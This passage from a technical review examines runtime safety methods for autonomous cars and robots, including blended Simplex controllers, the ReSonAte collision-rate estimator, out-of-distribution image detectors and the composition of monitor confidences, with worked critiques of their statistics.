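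The performance controller is a neural network, trained on 6,000 images, that converts the camera image and the current speed into a steering angle. The safe controller uses conventional image processing to find the lane lines, then steers straight ahead, 30° left or 30° right. It identified the type of track segment correctly in 89.6% of 3,000 test images. In tests of ten laps, the safe controller rarely left the track at speeds up to 0.35 m/s, but above that speed it did worse than the network. On the curves at 0.65 m/s, it left the track ten times and the network left it eight times. Switching from the network to the safe controller at high speed could therefore have made the car more likely to leave the track.

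Ramakrishna and colleagues also wanted to avoid abrupt changes of command, which can themselves do harm. In a pacemaker, for example, a jump from 65 to 120 beats a minute can make the patient dizzy. Their solution was to mix the two steering commands:

C = W₁·C_AC + W₂·C_BC, with W₁ + W₂ = 1

C_AC is the command of the performance controller, which the paper calls the advanced controller, and C_BC is the command of the safe, or baseline, controller. The classic Simplex architecture is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the other is 0.

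The car learned its weights by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of scores for each action in each state. The state consists of the two weights, the speed and the two proposed steering commands. An action raises, lowers or keeps W₁ in steps of 0.05, and does the same for the speed in small steps, which gives nine combinations. The reward after each action is

r = v(1 − t)

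where v is the speed and t depends on the lane lines in view: 0 for both, 0.5 for one and 10 for none. At 0.4 m/s the reward is 0.4 in the middle of the track, 0.2 near the edge and −3.6 off the track. The software then updates the table:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + 0.1 × [r + 0.4 × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s and a are the state and action, s′ is the state that follows, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The factor of 0.4 discounts later rewards, so a reward three steps ahead counts for 6.4% of its value. Three steps take about 0.4 seconds, so the car learned to react to its present position much more than to prepare for a distant bend.

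Like the expected-loss rule, this reward trades speed against safety. At a given speed, one cycle off the track cancels the reward from nine cycles in the middle of it. But the designers set that ratio by choosing a penalty of 10, and the software never estimates the probability of leaving the track.

After training, the network's weight was about 0.95 on straight segments, 0.85 near curves and 0.80 in curves, so the safe controller had at most a modest influence. If the network steered 30° left and the safe controller 30° right, the car would still steer 18° left with weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

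With the learned weights, the car left the track three times in ten laps at 0.65 m/s. Ramakrishna and colleagues report 60% fewer departures than with the network alone. The average speed was about 0.4 m/s, compared with 0.29 to 0.39 m/s for the individual controllers. Running both controllers and choosing the weights lengthened the control cycle from about 80 to 130 milliseconds.

The evidence for an improvement is modest. If two controllers had the same true rate of departures, chance alone would split eleven departures at least as unevenly as eight to three about 23% of the time. The car also learned its weights on the test track. The learning process adjusted the speed as well as the weights, so mixing may have contributed little to the higher average speed. Ramakrishna and colleagues did not test a classic Simplex decision manager on the car, so the experiment does not show whether mixing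 is better than switching.

### When a mixture of safe commands is unsafe

Suppose that an obstacle stands directly ahead of the delivery robot, which must turn by at least 10° to either side to miss it. The performance controller steers 20° left and the safe controller 20° right. Either command is safe, but an equal mixture sends the robot straight into the obstacle. Counting right as positive, the mixed angle is

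20° − 40° × W₁

which lies between −10° and 10° whenever W₁ is between 0.25 and 0.75. A gradual handover from one controller to the other has to pass through this range. With the steps of 0.05 and the control cycle of DeepNNCar, it would spend more than a second there. An abrupt switch would skip the range altogether.

If both controllers steered to the same side, at 15° and 25°, every mixture would miss the obstacle. A mixture of safe commands is certain to be safe when the safe commands form a convex set, meaning that every command between two safe ones is also safe. An obstacle breaks this condition by splitting the safe steering angles into two separate ranges.

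A similar condition can protect the recoverable set. In many machines, the rate of change of the score V depends linearly on the command, apart from a constant. If each controller's command makes V fall, a mixture of the two commands makes it fall at a weighted average of the two rates. However, this proof needs a single score that falls under both controllers, and that is usually impossible to guarantee for a neural network. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, cite this difficulty as a reason to prefer switching. They warn that conflicting commands can cancel out or hold the machine in a state that neither controller intended.

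Ramakrishna and colleagues recommend their method only for soft constraints, which a system may break with some penalty. Staying on a track on a laboratory floor is a soft constraint, unlike avoiding pedestrians.

### Letting the safety software use learned information

A safe controller that intervenes too often is also a problem. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for cars that may overlook obstacles. An earlier design, Perception Simplex, uses a conventional lidar program to check for obstacles that the learned driving system has missed. The program always detects an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. This determines a speed below which the car can stop in time. But the program has no information about lane positions, so it also brakes for harmless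 objects beside the road.

Synergistic Simplex adds communication in both directions. The safety program alerts the learned system to the missed obstacle so it can try to plan a new path before the brakes come on. The safety program also receives lane positions from the learned lane detector. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane and ignores the rest.

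Safety standards normally forbid a safety program to rely on unverified information. Bansal and colleagues prove that the protection against missed obstacles survives if the lane detector is correct and if neither learned detector depends on the other's output. The protection weakens when both detectors fail together. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error misleads the planner, f₂ the same for a missed obstacle, and f₃ the probability that a lane error misleads the safety program. The probability of a faulty plan is then

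f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁)

compared with f₁ under Perception Simplex. Bansal and colleagues describe the increase as marginal, but its size depends on the values. With invented values of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5, the probability doubles from 0.30 to 0.62. The two detectors also share the same sensor data, so heavy spray might well make both fail at once.

In simulation, with ten runs for each design, the learned system alone hit every obstacle in its own lane that it failed to detect. Both safety designs stopped the car each time. When the obstacle was in a neighbouring lane, the car completed its route in one run out of ten under Perception Simplex and in seven out of ten with lane information. In a separate simulation of the replanning link, the car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs. No test combined the two links. The guarantee also holds only if the sensors work and obstacles are stationary or moving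 away, so it would not have covered the woman in Tempe, who was walking into the car's path.

### Recoverable sets that depend on context

A single recoverable set has to hold in the worst conditions that the machine may meet, and this can make it very small. The method of Jäger and colleagues computes a separate set for each range of conditions before the robot enters service. In their example, a wheeled robot must stay within 1 metre of a planned path, and the relevant condition is the path's curvature. At runtime the software estimates which ranges of curvature lie ahead and keeps only the states that are recoverable in all of them:

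A_runtime = the intersection of A_k over the ranges k that apply now

Leaving out irrelevant ranges can only enlarge the result. The decision manager can also choose between two safe controllers, a slower one that can recover from more states and a faster one. It accepts a command from the performance controller if at least one safe controller could recover from the predicted state.

This brings the Simplex test closer to detector-based methods, because the decision now depends partly on a measurement of present conditions. The method could treat other conditions, such as the weather, in the same way. It still produces only a yes or no, and a measurement error can cause it to select the wrong set. For instance, Jäger and colleagues found that smoothing the curvature estimate over a long stretch of path can hide a sharp bend.

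They tested the decision manager by temporarily reversing the performance controller's steering. In 4,000 simulated runs in which the robot moved exactly as the model predicted, it never strayed more than 0.982 metres from the path, even though the decision manager looked only one control cycle (0.05 seconds) ahead. Having two safe controllers gave the performance controller slightly more freedom, raising the average deviation at the forward switch from about 0.40 to 0.44 metres.

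The real robot did much worse with the same short prediction. On circular tracks, its largest deviations in metres were:

| Prediction time | Slower safe controller | Faster safe controller | Both available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 | 9.46 | 10.82 |
| 0.25 s | 1.69 | 2.31 | 1.96 |
| 0.50 s | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.11 |
| 0.75 s | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

The model omits wheel slip and the delay before the motors respond. Jäger and colleagues compensated by predicting further ahead, choosing the prediction time by trial and error. With a prediction time of half a second, the robot with both safe controllers still broke the 1-metre limit in 3 of 43 interventions. The mathematical guarantee therefore did not hold on the real robot, and nothing in the decision manager's output indicated how likely it was to fail. The check was fast, taking 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds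 at worst.

With a prediction time of 0.6 seconds, the robot then followed an urban route, controlled by a neural network trained on human driving. In three runs it stayed within 0.42 metres of the path, with about one intervention per run.

### Two driving systems in a commercial car

Mercedes-Benz now sells a car with a similar design, the new CLA. NVIDIA states that its driving software in the car uses a learned end-to-end system for core driving and a parallel conventional system for redundancy and "safety guardrails". NVIDIA's product page describes the conventional system as safety-certified, and NVIDIA says the same of its planning and perception functions.

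Neither description gives a rule for choosing between the two systems. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026), a news report on a demonstration, reports that the car picks the "safest and most comfortable path", which is usually the learned system's. This criterion doesn't specify how the software measures safety or how much safety it would trade for comfort.

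## ReSonAte: a collision rate computed from bow-tie diagrams

ReSonAte (Runtime Safety Evaluation in Autonomous Systems) estimates how many collisions per minute a machine would have under present conditions, which is the kind of estimate that Simplex decision managers lack. It updates the estimate as the weather, the faults and the detector outputs change. Hartsell and colleagues at Vanderbilt University start from the bow-tie diagram that engineers draw during design and make each part of it depend on current conditions. They tested the method on a simulated car and, more briefly, on a simulated underwater vehicle.

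### The diagram and the state

The car drives through a town in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A neural network uses images from three forward cameras to plan the car's path and speed. A separate emergency braking system uses two radars to measure the distance to the object ahead. It overrides the network when the car's stopping distance is longer than that. The diagram covers one hazard, an obstruction in the road.

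| Part of the diagram | Content for the car |
|---|---|
| Threats | A pedestrian crosses the road, or another vehicle is in the car's path |
| Prevention barrier | The neural network responds to the obstruction and slows the car |
| Top event | The car approaches the obstruction at an unsafe speed |
| Recovery barrier | Emergency braking |
| Consequence | Collision |

Threats are ordinary occurrences that do no harm by themselves. The top event is the loss of control over the hazard, though the recovery barrier may still restore control. Each event has a severity class, and the designers set a maximum acceptable rate for each class.

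ReSonAte accepts only simple diagrams, in which each threat leads through its own barriers to a single top event and separate paths lead from that event to the consequences. Such a diagram cannot represent emergency braking that saves a pedestrian but causes a rear-end collision, the kind of side effect that worried Uber.

The state s consists of the faults present in the system, the environmental conditions and the detector outputs. Each threat's rate and each barrier's probability of success may depend on s. The designers choose which variables to use for each part of the diagram. They use the rainfall and whether the radar works for emergency braking, and seven detector outputs for the neural network.

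### From threats to collisions

Write R(t | s) for the rate of threat t in state s, and P(b | s) for the probability that barrier b succeeds. With one barrier on each path, the rate of the top event is

R(top | s) = sum over threats t of R(t | s) × (1 − P(b_t | s))

where b_t is the barrier for threat t. The collision rate is what remains after the recovery barrier r:

R(collision | s) = R(top | s) × (1 − P(r | s))

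If a path has several barriers, their failure probabilities multiply.

In an invented example, threats arrive at 1.5 a minute. The learned controller handles 90% of them, leaving 0.15 unsafe approaches a minute. Emergency braking stops 80% of those, leaving 0.03 collisions a minute. A blocked camera then lowers the controller's success rate to 50%, and a radar failure lowers the braking system's to zero.

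| Condition | Unsafe approaches per minute | Collisions per minute | Chance of a collision in one minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0.15 | 0.03 | 3% |
| Camera blocked | 0.75 | 0.15 | 14% |
| Radar failed | 0.15 | 0.15 | 14% |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.75 | 53% |

Either fault alone multiplies the collision rate by five, and both together multiply it by 25. The same camera alarm therefore adds 0.12 collisions a minute when the radar works and 0.60 when it has failed, but a fixed alarm threshold would trigger the same response in both cases.

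Multiplying the failure probabilities is correct only if the barriers fail independently once the state is known. Rain can affect both cameras and radar without breaking this condition if the state includes rain. If the barriers share a cause of failure that the designers left out of the state, such as an unstable power supply, the estimate will usually be too low.

Another problem arises when the state is uncertain and the software has to average over the possibilities. The paper's equations for this case average the rate of the top event and the probability that the recovery barrier fails separately, then multiply the two averages. Suppose that in the example there is a 50% chance that everything works and a 50% chance that both camera and radar have failed. The correct average is (0.03 + 0.75)/2, or 0.39 collisions a minute. The separate averages are 0.45 unsafe approaches a minute and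 a 60% chance that braking fails, which multiply to 0.27 collisions a minute. The error disappears when the state is known. Hartsell and colleagues assumed that ReSonAte receives the environmental conditions as known values, so the flaw would matter mainly in a vehicle that has to infer the weather or its own faults.

### How the image detector produces a number

Six of the network's seven state variables are simple alarms. Each of the three cameras has a blur detector, which measures how sharply brightness changes across the image, and an occlusion detector, which detects connected black pixels covering more than 15% of the image. The seventh comes from a detector of out-of-distribution images, whose output is a number that grows as evidence accumulates.

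The detector begins with a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. An encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, 100 in this case, and a decoder tries to rebuild the image from them. The encoder actually gives a mean and a spread for each number, and the decoder works from random draws. Training maximises

reconstruction accuracy − β × D

where D measures how far the encoder's distributions are from a standard normal distribution. A larger β makes the encoder keep less information about each image. Hartsell and colleagues set β to 1.2 and trained the autoencoder on 6,000 images of clear and rainy scenes. It learned to rebuild such scenes and tends to do worse on others, so the mean squared error between the original image and the rebuilt one can serve as a strangeness score.

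Whether a score is high depends on the scores of ordinary images. The next step, conformal prediction, compares the new image with a calibration set of familiar images that played no part in training. The p-value is the share of calibration images that score at least as high as the new one:

p = (number of calibration images with an equal or higher score) / (size of the calibration set)

If 20 of 1,000 calibration images score at least as high as the new image, p is 0.02. For new images from the same source as the calibration set, p is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

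One low p-value is weak evidence, because 2% of ordinary images have a p-value of 0.02 or less. The detector therefore combines the p-values of several images into a martingale. Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues (2012), in *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line*, explain a martingale as the capital of a gambler who starts with 1 and can never go bankrupt. In the version that ReSonAte uses, the gambler bets on low p-values, and the capital after several images is

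M = product over the images of ε × p^(ε − 1)

where ε is a constant between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. When the images are familiar, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the bets bring no advantage. Two successive images with p-values of 0.01 raise the capital from 1 to 25.

If the images are familiar, the probability that the capital ever reaches C is at most 1/C, a result known as Ville's inequality. Fedorova and colleagues mention raising the alarm when the capital reaches 20 as one of two rules of thumb. The chance of a false alarm is then at most 5%, however long the sequence.

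This guarantee requires the images to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. Video frames don't meet this requirement. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, point out that successive frames are correlated, which makes the martingale climb even in familiar scenes. One remedy is to compute the martingale over a short window in which little changes except noise, such as the last 20 images in *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE* (Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues, 2021). The 5% limit then applies to a single window at best, and a car that starts a new window with every frame tests thousands of windows an hour.

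### What the detector can and cannot tell

Cai and Koutsoukos tested a related autoencoder detector on a car that estimates the distance to a stopped vehicle from camera images. The training images contained light simulated rain. In 92 of 200 test runs the rain became heavier than in training, and in one of these the distance estimate was wrong by almost 11 metres and the car crashed. With suitable settings, the detector caught all 92 runs and raised no false alarm in the other 108. On average, the alarm came about 0.9 seconds after the rain exceeded the training range. At the test's initial speeds of 90 to 100 km/h, a car covers about 25 metres in that time. Cai and Koutsoukos appear to have tuned the settings on the same 200 runs, so the results probably overstate the detector's accuracy somewhat.

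Their second test used black lines painted on the road to mislead a network that steers by camera. The detector raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69 of them. Cai and Koutsoukos leave open whether the images alone would be enough to distinguish the harmful cases from the harmless ones.

Detection by reconstruction error is also less reliable for images near the edge of the training data, as Ramakrishna and colleagues note in their detector paper. Their alternative uses the encoder's internal numbers, some of which vary mainly with one feature, such as rain or brightness, so it can identify which feature is unfamiliar. They suggest that if heavy rain is causing errors in the camera network, the car could switch to a controller that relies on radar or lidar.

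ReSonAte uses the simpler reconstruction method. In tests on high-brightness scenes, its detector reached an F1 score of 98%. This score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unfamiliar scenes that the detector catches. ReSonAte has to use simulated driving to estimate how well the neural network performs in such scenes.

### Measuring the barriers

Hartsell and colleagues wrote a small scenario language to generate scenes for the simulator. To measure how well the neural network responds to a vehicle ahead, they generated scenes in which such a vehicle was the only threat. Every unsafe approach must then come from that threat, so

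P(b | s) = 1 − R(top | s) / R(t | s)

Each of the 300 scenes contained the threat once, which reduced the measurement to counting. The weather and the camera faults varied freely. For each alarm, let n be the number of scenes in which it was active and k the number of those that led to an unsafe approach. The estimate follows Laplace's rule of succession:

P(b | alarm) = 1 − (k + 1)/(n + 2)

The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so four successes and no failures give an estimated success probability of 0.83 instead of 1. Without this adjustment, a short run of luck could give a barrier a success probability of 1, which would reduce the estimated rate of every event beyond it to zero. The braking analysis of Werling and colleagues used the same adjustment to estimate a failure probability of 1/1002 from 1,000 encounters without a failure.

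The barriers turned out to be weak. The neural network's overall success was only about 0.4. A blur alarm on the right camera lowered it to 0.270, compared with 0.443 without the alarm, while an occlusion alarm on the left or right camera made almost no difference (0.395 against 0.404). Emergency braking depended heavily on rain, because the simulated radar became noisier as the rain increased:

| Rain, as a share of the simulator's maximum | Success of emergency braking |
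|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 0.833 |
| 20% to 40% | 0.700 |
| 40% to 60% | 0.714 |
| 60% to 80% | 0.042 |
| Over 80% | 0.056 |

These values may rest on few encounters. If Laplace's rule produced them, 0.833 could come from as few as four encounters, all successful, 0.042 from as few as 22 with no successes, and 0.056 from as few as 16 with no successes. The sharp fall at 60% is probably real, but the small rises within the table probably are not.

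For the image detector, whose output is continuous, Hartsell and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the simulated outcomes. A later paper from the same group, Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues (2022), *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, gives the curve for a similar car. With m for the detector's output, the success term is

1 − 1/(1 + e^(−0.049(m − 5.754)))

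On this curve, the controller's chance of success falls as unfamiliarity increases, from 0.57 at m = 0 to 0.33 at m = 20 and 0.07 at m = 60.

### Combining the alarms

Six alarms that are each on or off have 64 possible combinations. Spread evenly, 300 scenes would provide fewer than five for each combination, and rare combinations might not occur at all. Hartsell and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of each variable separately and combined the results by a formula. For n variables it is

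P(b | s₁, …, sₙ) = P(b | s₁) × … × P(b | sₙ) / P(b)^(n − 1)

where P(b) is the barrier's overall success.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule and two assumptions. The first is that the variables are independent once it is known whether the barrier succeeds, as in a naive Bayes classifier. Bayes' rule then gives the expression above multiplied by a correction,

P(s₁) × … × P(sₙ) / P(s₁, …, sₙ)

The second assumption is that the variables are also independent of one another overall, which makes the correction equal to 1. Hartsell and colleagues used this simplification for all their estimates.

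The printed formula has an indexing error. The variables run from s₀ to s_m, so there are m + 1 of them and the exponent should be m, but the paper has m − 1. With an overall success of 0.4, the error would make every estimate 2.5 times too small. It is probably only a misprint, because Ramakrishna and colleagues write the formula out in 2022 with six alarm terms, each divided by 0.4, and one undivided term for the image detector, which gives the correct exponent of six for seven variables.

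A more serious problem is that the two assumptions generally cannot both be true. Suppose that a barrier succeeds 80% of the time, and that either of two alarms alone lowers this to 50%. The barrier's success rate when both alarms are active depends on how the alarms are related.

The odds of success are 4 to 1 without information about the alarms and 1 to 1 with one alarm, so one alarm divides the odds by four. If the two alarms are independent given the outcome, the second divides them by four again, to 1 to 4, which is a success probability of 0.2. If the second detector duplicates the first, its alarm adds no information and the probability stays at 0.5.

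The shortcut gives

0.5 × 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.31

Applied to failure, with an overall probability of 0.2, the same formula gives

0.5 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 1.25

which is impossible for a probability. Both alarms become more likely when the barrier fails, so they must tend to occur together, and they cannot be independent overall. Dividing 0.31 by the sum of the two results, 1.56, restores the correct answer of 0.2 for alarms that are independent given the outcome.

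The paper states the first assumption only for cases in which the barrier succeeds. That narrower reading removes the contradiction but makes the assumption about failures implausible, because the two alarms would have to occur together during failures only about half as often as expected by chance.

With 1.5 threats a minute and emergency braking that stops 80% of unsafe approaches, the three answers correspond to these collision rates:

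| Relation between the two alarms | Barrier success | Collisions per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Independent given the outcome | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| The paper's shortcut | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Duplicates | 0.50 | 0.15 |

Here the shortcut formula's result happens to fall between the two cases, but with more duplicates it is badly wrong. For six copies of the same alarm, the formula gives a success probability of 0.05 when the true value is still 0.5. Mud splashed across all three cameras could come close to that situation.

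In the simulated car the contradiction was mild, because most alarms were only weakly related to the outcome. With the published values, and without a constant factor for sensor failures, the formula gives a success probability of 0.72 and a failure probability of 0.36 when no alarm is active and the image detector's output is zero. The total is 1.09 instead of 1. The shortcut becomes more dangerous as engineers improve their detectors, since strong alarms about the same failure must overlap more. Some other methods of combining monitors tolerate such dependence.

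The estimates also depend on the mix of conditions in the simulated scenes. If an alarm divides the odds of success by four, a controller with an overall success rate of 80% drops to 50%. On easier roads, where its overall success rate is 95%, the same alarm would lower it only to 83%, so a table that still listed 50% would overstate the danger. The delivery robot in the dry city had the same base-rate problem, but with the lens instead of the barrier.

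### Results for the simulated car

The main test used 608 one-minute simulated runs with varying cloud, rain and standing water. Some runs also had bright, blurred or partly blocked images. The average was 0.829 collisions a minute, far higher than for cars on public roads.

Hartsell and colleagues compared ReSonAte's changing estimate with a fixed rate of 0.829 by calculating the probability each assigned to the observed numbers of collisions. The log likelihood was −709.8 for the changing estimate and −740.7 for the fixed rate. The paper calls the difference of 30.9 a likelihood ratio, but it is the logarithm of one. The ratio is e^30.9, or about 26 trillion. It is this large mostly because it combines 608 runs. On average, the changing estimate assigned each outcome a probability about 5% higher than the fixed rate did.

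The fixed rate is also a weak baseline, even though it was set with hindsight. Comparing against a table with one rate for dry weather and another for heavy rain would have tested whether the diagram and the image detector improve on a rain measurement alone. Hartsell and colleagues also used a few of their 46 sampled weather scenes to estimate the barriers, so the data for fitting and testing probably overlap.

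For six scenes of increasing difficulty, each repeated 20 times, the estimated and observed rates were:

| Scene | Estimated collisions per minute | Observed collisions per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 1.96 | 1.67 |

The estimates follow the overall increase. With only 20 runs per scene, chance could easily produce any one of the gaps between the columns.

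The full set of runs gives better evidence about calibration. Hartsell and colleagues fitted a straight line to the observed collisions as a function of the estimate x. The line is 0.520x + 0.283 for all the data and 0.848x + 0.159 for estimates up to 1.0, while perfect calibration would give x. At an estimate of 3 collisions a minute, the first line gives only 1.84, consistent with their report that the method overestimates when the estimate is above 1.0.

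The second line shows the opposite error, underestimation, at low rates. It predicts 0.33 collisions a minute at an estimate of 0.2, and 0.24 at an estimate of 0.1. This error could matter more for a decision manager, because low estimates would leave the performance controller in charge. Engineers could correct both errors by rescaling the estimates, given enough outcomes at low rates.

### The time cost of the detectors

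ReSonAte's calculation takes about 0.3 milliseconds per cycle, but the detectors that feed it are far slower. The neural network alone took 0.024 seconds per cycle. Adding the detectors raised this to 0.217 seconds and increased graphics memory use from 47% to 87%. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 0.3 metres in the shorter cycle and 3 metres in the longer one. If the controller has to wait for the detectors, it reacts more slowly, so the monitoring itself adds to the risk.

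The delay is avoidable. Cai and Koutsoukos timed a detector that uses a network trained to map familiar images close to a single point, and it took about 2 milliseconds per image. Their autoencoder detector took 37 milliseconds when it generated ten reconstructions of each image. The detectors could also run in parallel with the controller without lengthening its cycle, but the risk estimate would then be slightly out of date.

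ReSonAte's estimate fluctuates, so Hartsell and colleagues averaged the last 20 values, which adds a further delay. At one estimate every 0.217 seconds, 20 values cover more than four seconds. An average over that period would respond fast enough to gradually increasing rain but too slowly to a van that suddenly blocks the road.

### The underwater vehicle

The second example is a simulated BlueROV2, a small underwater vehicle with six thrusters. It follows a pipeline on the seabed and uses sonar to avoid obstacles. The threat is an obstacle within 30 metres, and the top event is an obstacle within 5 metres. The learned component is a neural network that detects when a thruster has lost power. Hartsell and colleagues estimated the barriers from 350 simulations with different obstacle sizes, distances and thruster faults.

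In one run, a thruster's efficiency fell to 60% after 45 seconds, and the estimated probability of a collision rose to 0.25. The vehicle's contingency software then redistributed the work among the thrusters, and the estimate fell to 0.15. If these probabilities are for one minute, as for the car, the corresponding collision rate fell by 44%, from 0.29 to 0.16 per minute.

The example shows that the method can represent a repair as well as a fault. It does not establish that the risk estimates are accurate, because Hartsell and colleagues were still checking them against many simulations. The risk estimate did not influence the repair, because the contingency software reacted directly to the thruster detector.

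### Searching for rare dangerous scenes

Random scenes were enough to measure these barriers only because both prototypes failed often. A well-developed car might go through millions of random scenes before its emergency braking failed once. Ramakrishna and colleagues therefore used ReSonAte in their 2022 paper to guide the choice of scenes. They scored each scene by its average estimated collision rate plus penalties for violations such as running a red light. They called a scene high-risk if its score was above 0.65, the 95th percentile of the scores in their calibration scenes.

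They developed two search methods. One of them, random neighbourhood search, picks scenes at random until one is high-risk, then tries similar scenes. Rain and cloud, for example, may change by at most five percentage points from one scene to the next. Once the search has found enough similar scenes, it goes back to picking at random.

Guided Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model that predicts the score of any untested scene x, with a mean μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). The next scene is the one that maximises

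μ(x) + √β × σ(x)

This β is unrelated to the one in the autoencoder. A larger value makes the search favor unexplored conditions over those near scenes that have already scored highly. Ramakrishna and colleagues set it to 30.

They compared both methods with a regular grid, random search and the Halton sequence, which spreads its samples evenly. Each method chose 250 scenes. The last column follows from their figures:

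| Method | High-risk scenes | Total time (minutes) | High-risk scenes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 56% | 309 | 27 |
| Random | 66% | 323 | 31 |
| Halton | 71% | 315 | 34 |
| Random neighbourhood | 83% | 332 | 38 |
| Guided Bayesian optimisation | 92% | 897 | 15 |

Guided Bayesian optimisation has the highest percentage of high-risk scenes but finds the fewest per hour, even though it started from the results of the random search. It would be worthwhile where each simulation takes a long time compared with the calculation that selects it. For a simulator as fast as this one, the neighbourhood search is the better choice.

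Two results cast doubt on the risk scores. A threshold at the 95th percentile should select about 5% of scenes like those used for calibration, but 66% of the scenes from random search scored above it, so either the test scenes were much harsher than the calibration scenes or the scores were too high. The car also committed few violations in the scenes scored as high-risk. Ramakrishna and colleagues attribute this to a well-trained neural network and working emergency braking. But those are the two barriers in the diagram, so an accurate collision rate would already account for their success.

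The search also depends on the risk model it is meant to improve, so it will tend to find more of the dangers that ReSonAte already recognises, such as heavy rain at dusk. A danger that triggers no detector and does not appear in the diagram raises the score only if the car commits a violation.

The scenes were still useful for training. Ramakrishna and colleagues added 50 of them to the neural network's training data and tested the old and new networks in 80 scenes. Violations, including collisions, occurred in 11 scenes with the old network and 6 with the new one. The test scenes included some in which the old network had failed before, which biases the comparison in favour of the new one. In the best case for the new network, it passed five scenes that the old one had failed and failed none that the old one had passed. Even then, chance would produce a split that uneven about 6% of the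 time. Both networks continued to run red lights.

### From the rate to a choice of controller

In ReSonAte's workflow diagram, the risk estimate goes to a decision manager, which could use it to select a controller, for example. Hartsell and colleagues left that step to future work. The neural network drove the car throughout the experiments, and only emergency braking, which followed its own radar rule, could override it. The 608 runs therefore test the accuracy of the estimate, not whether acting on it would prevent collisions. A Vanderbilt dissertation on the wider research programme, *Dynamic Safety Assurance of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, also treats assessing risk and choosing a control action as separate components. Dynamic Simplex later implemented controller switching based on estimated risk.

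Hartsell and colleagues outline a simple rule. When the estimated rate of a consequence exceeds the acceptable maximum for its severity class, the machine carries out a contingency plan, such as stopping the car or surfacing the underwater vehicle. This rule is based only on the risk of continuing. To compare controllers, ReSonAte would need a second set of barrier probabilities, measured while the safe controller is running, and an estimate of the harm that switching could cause.

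In the invented example at the start, a blocked camera and a failed radar each produce 0.15 collisions a minute. Suppose the safe controller steers and brakes by radar alone. A forward switch then takes control away from the component that has lost its input when the camera is blocked, but it hands the car to a controller without a working sensor when the radar has failed.

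## Combining several monitors: an underwater vehicle and a mobile robot

Any machine with more than one detector needs a rule for combining the detectors' outputs, and ReSonAte's rule gives wrong answers when two alarms overlap. Confidence composition starts with a mathematical proof that the machine is safe and estimates the probability that the proof still applies. DeepDECS counts how often a neural network is right under each combination of check results, then uses the counts to design the controller. Monitors based on hidden Markov models track the probabilities of conditions that no detector observes directly.

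### Confidence in the assumptions of a proof

Reachability analysis can prove that a machine with a neural network controller will stay safe, but only under assumptions about where it starts, how it moves and how accurate its sensors are. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, estimate at runtime whether those assumptions hold. Their method has three steps:

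1. Engineers prove safety under explicit assumptions and write down which combination is enough. If the proof needs both a good starting position and normal steering, the combination is "A₁ and A₂". If either of two redundant sensors is enough, it is "A₁ or A₂".
2. They build a monitor for each assumption, which outputs a confidence M, the estimated probability that the assumption holds. They calibrate each monitor on recorded runs.
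3. A composition function turns the separate confidences into one confidence that the proof applies.

Ruchkin and colleagues propose five functions for the case where all assumptions must hold. With two monitors that output 0.9 and 0.6, they work as follows:

| Function | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Product | M₁M₂ | 0.54 |
| Power product | (M₁M₂)² | 0.29 |
| Weighted average | w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ | 0.75 with equal weights |
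| Logistic regression | 1/(1 + e^(−w₀ − w₁M₁ − w₂M₂)) | Depends on the fitted weights |
| Sequential Bayes | previous confidence × P(M₁, M₂ given that both hold) / P(M₁, M₂) | Depends on the recorded data |

The product is exact if the assumptions are independent and the monitors are perfectly calibrated. The weighted average gives more weight to the monitor whose output varies less. If the monitors are right, its result of 0.75 is too high, because the probability that both assumptions hold cannot exceed the probability that the less likely one holds.

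Logistic regression and sequential Bayes require recordings in which all the monitors ran together. The printed Bayes formula also has no step that keeps its result below 1, so two successive readings with a ratio of 1.5 would raise a confidence of 0.5 to 1.125.

### When calibration carries over

Calibrated monitors do not guarantee a calibrated combination. For the product of two monitors, Ruchkin and colleagues prove a bound under three conditions:

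- The two assumptions are independent of each other once the combined confidence is known.
- Each monitor's output contains everything that the combined confidence reveals about its assumption.
- Knowing the combined confidence does not make either monitor's output more variable.

Let e₁ and e₂ be the monitors' largest calibration errors at any confidence level, and σ₁ and σ₂ the standard deviations of their outputs. The average calibration error of the product is then at most

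max(4e₁e₂, σ₁σ₂ + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂)

With errors of 0.05 and standard deviations of 0.2, this bound is 0.14. The corresponding bound for the weighted average is never below 0.5, so it offers little assurance.

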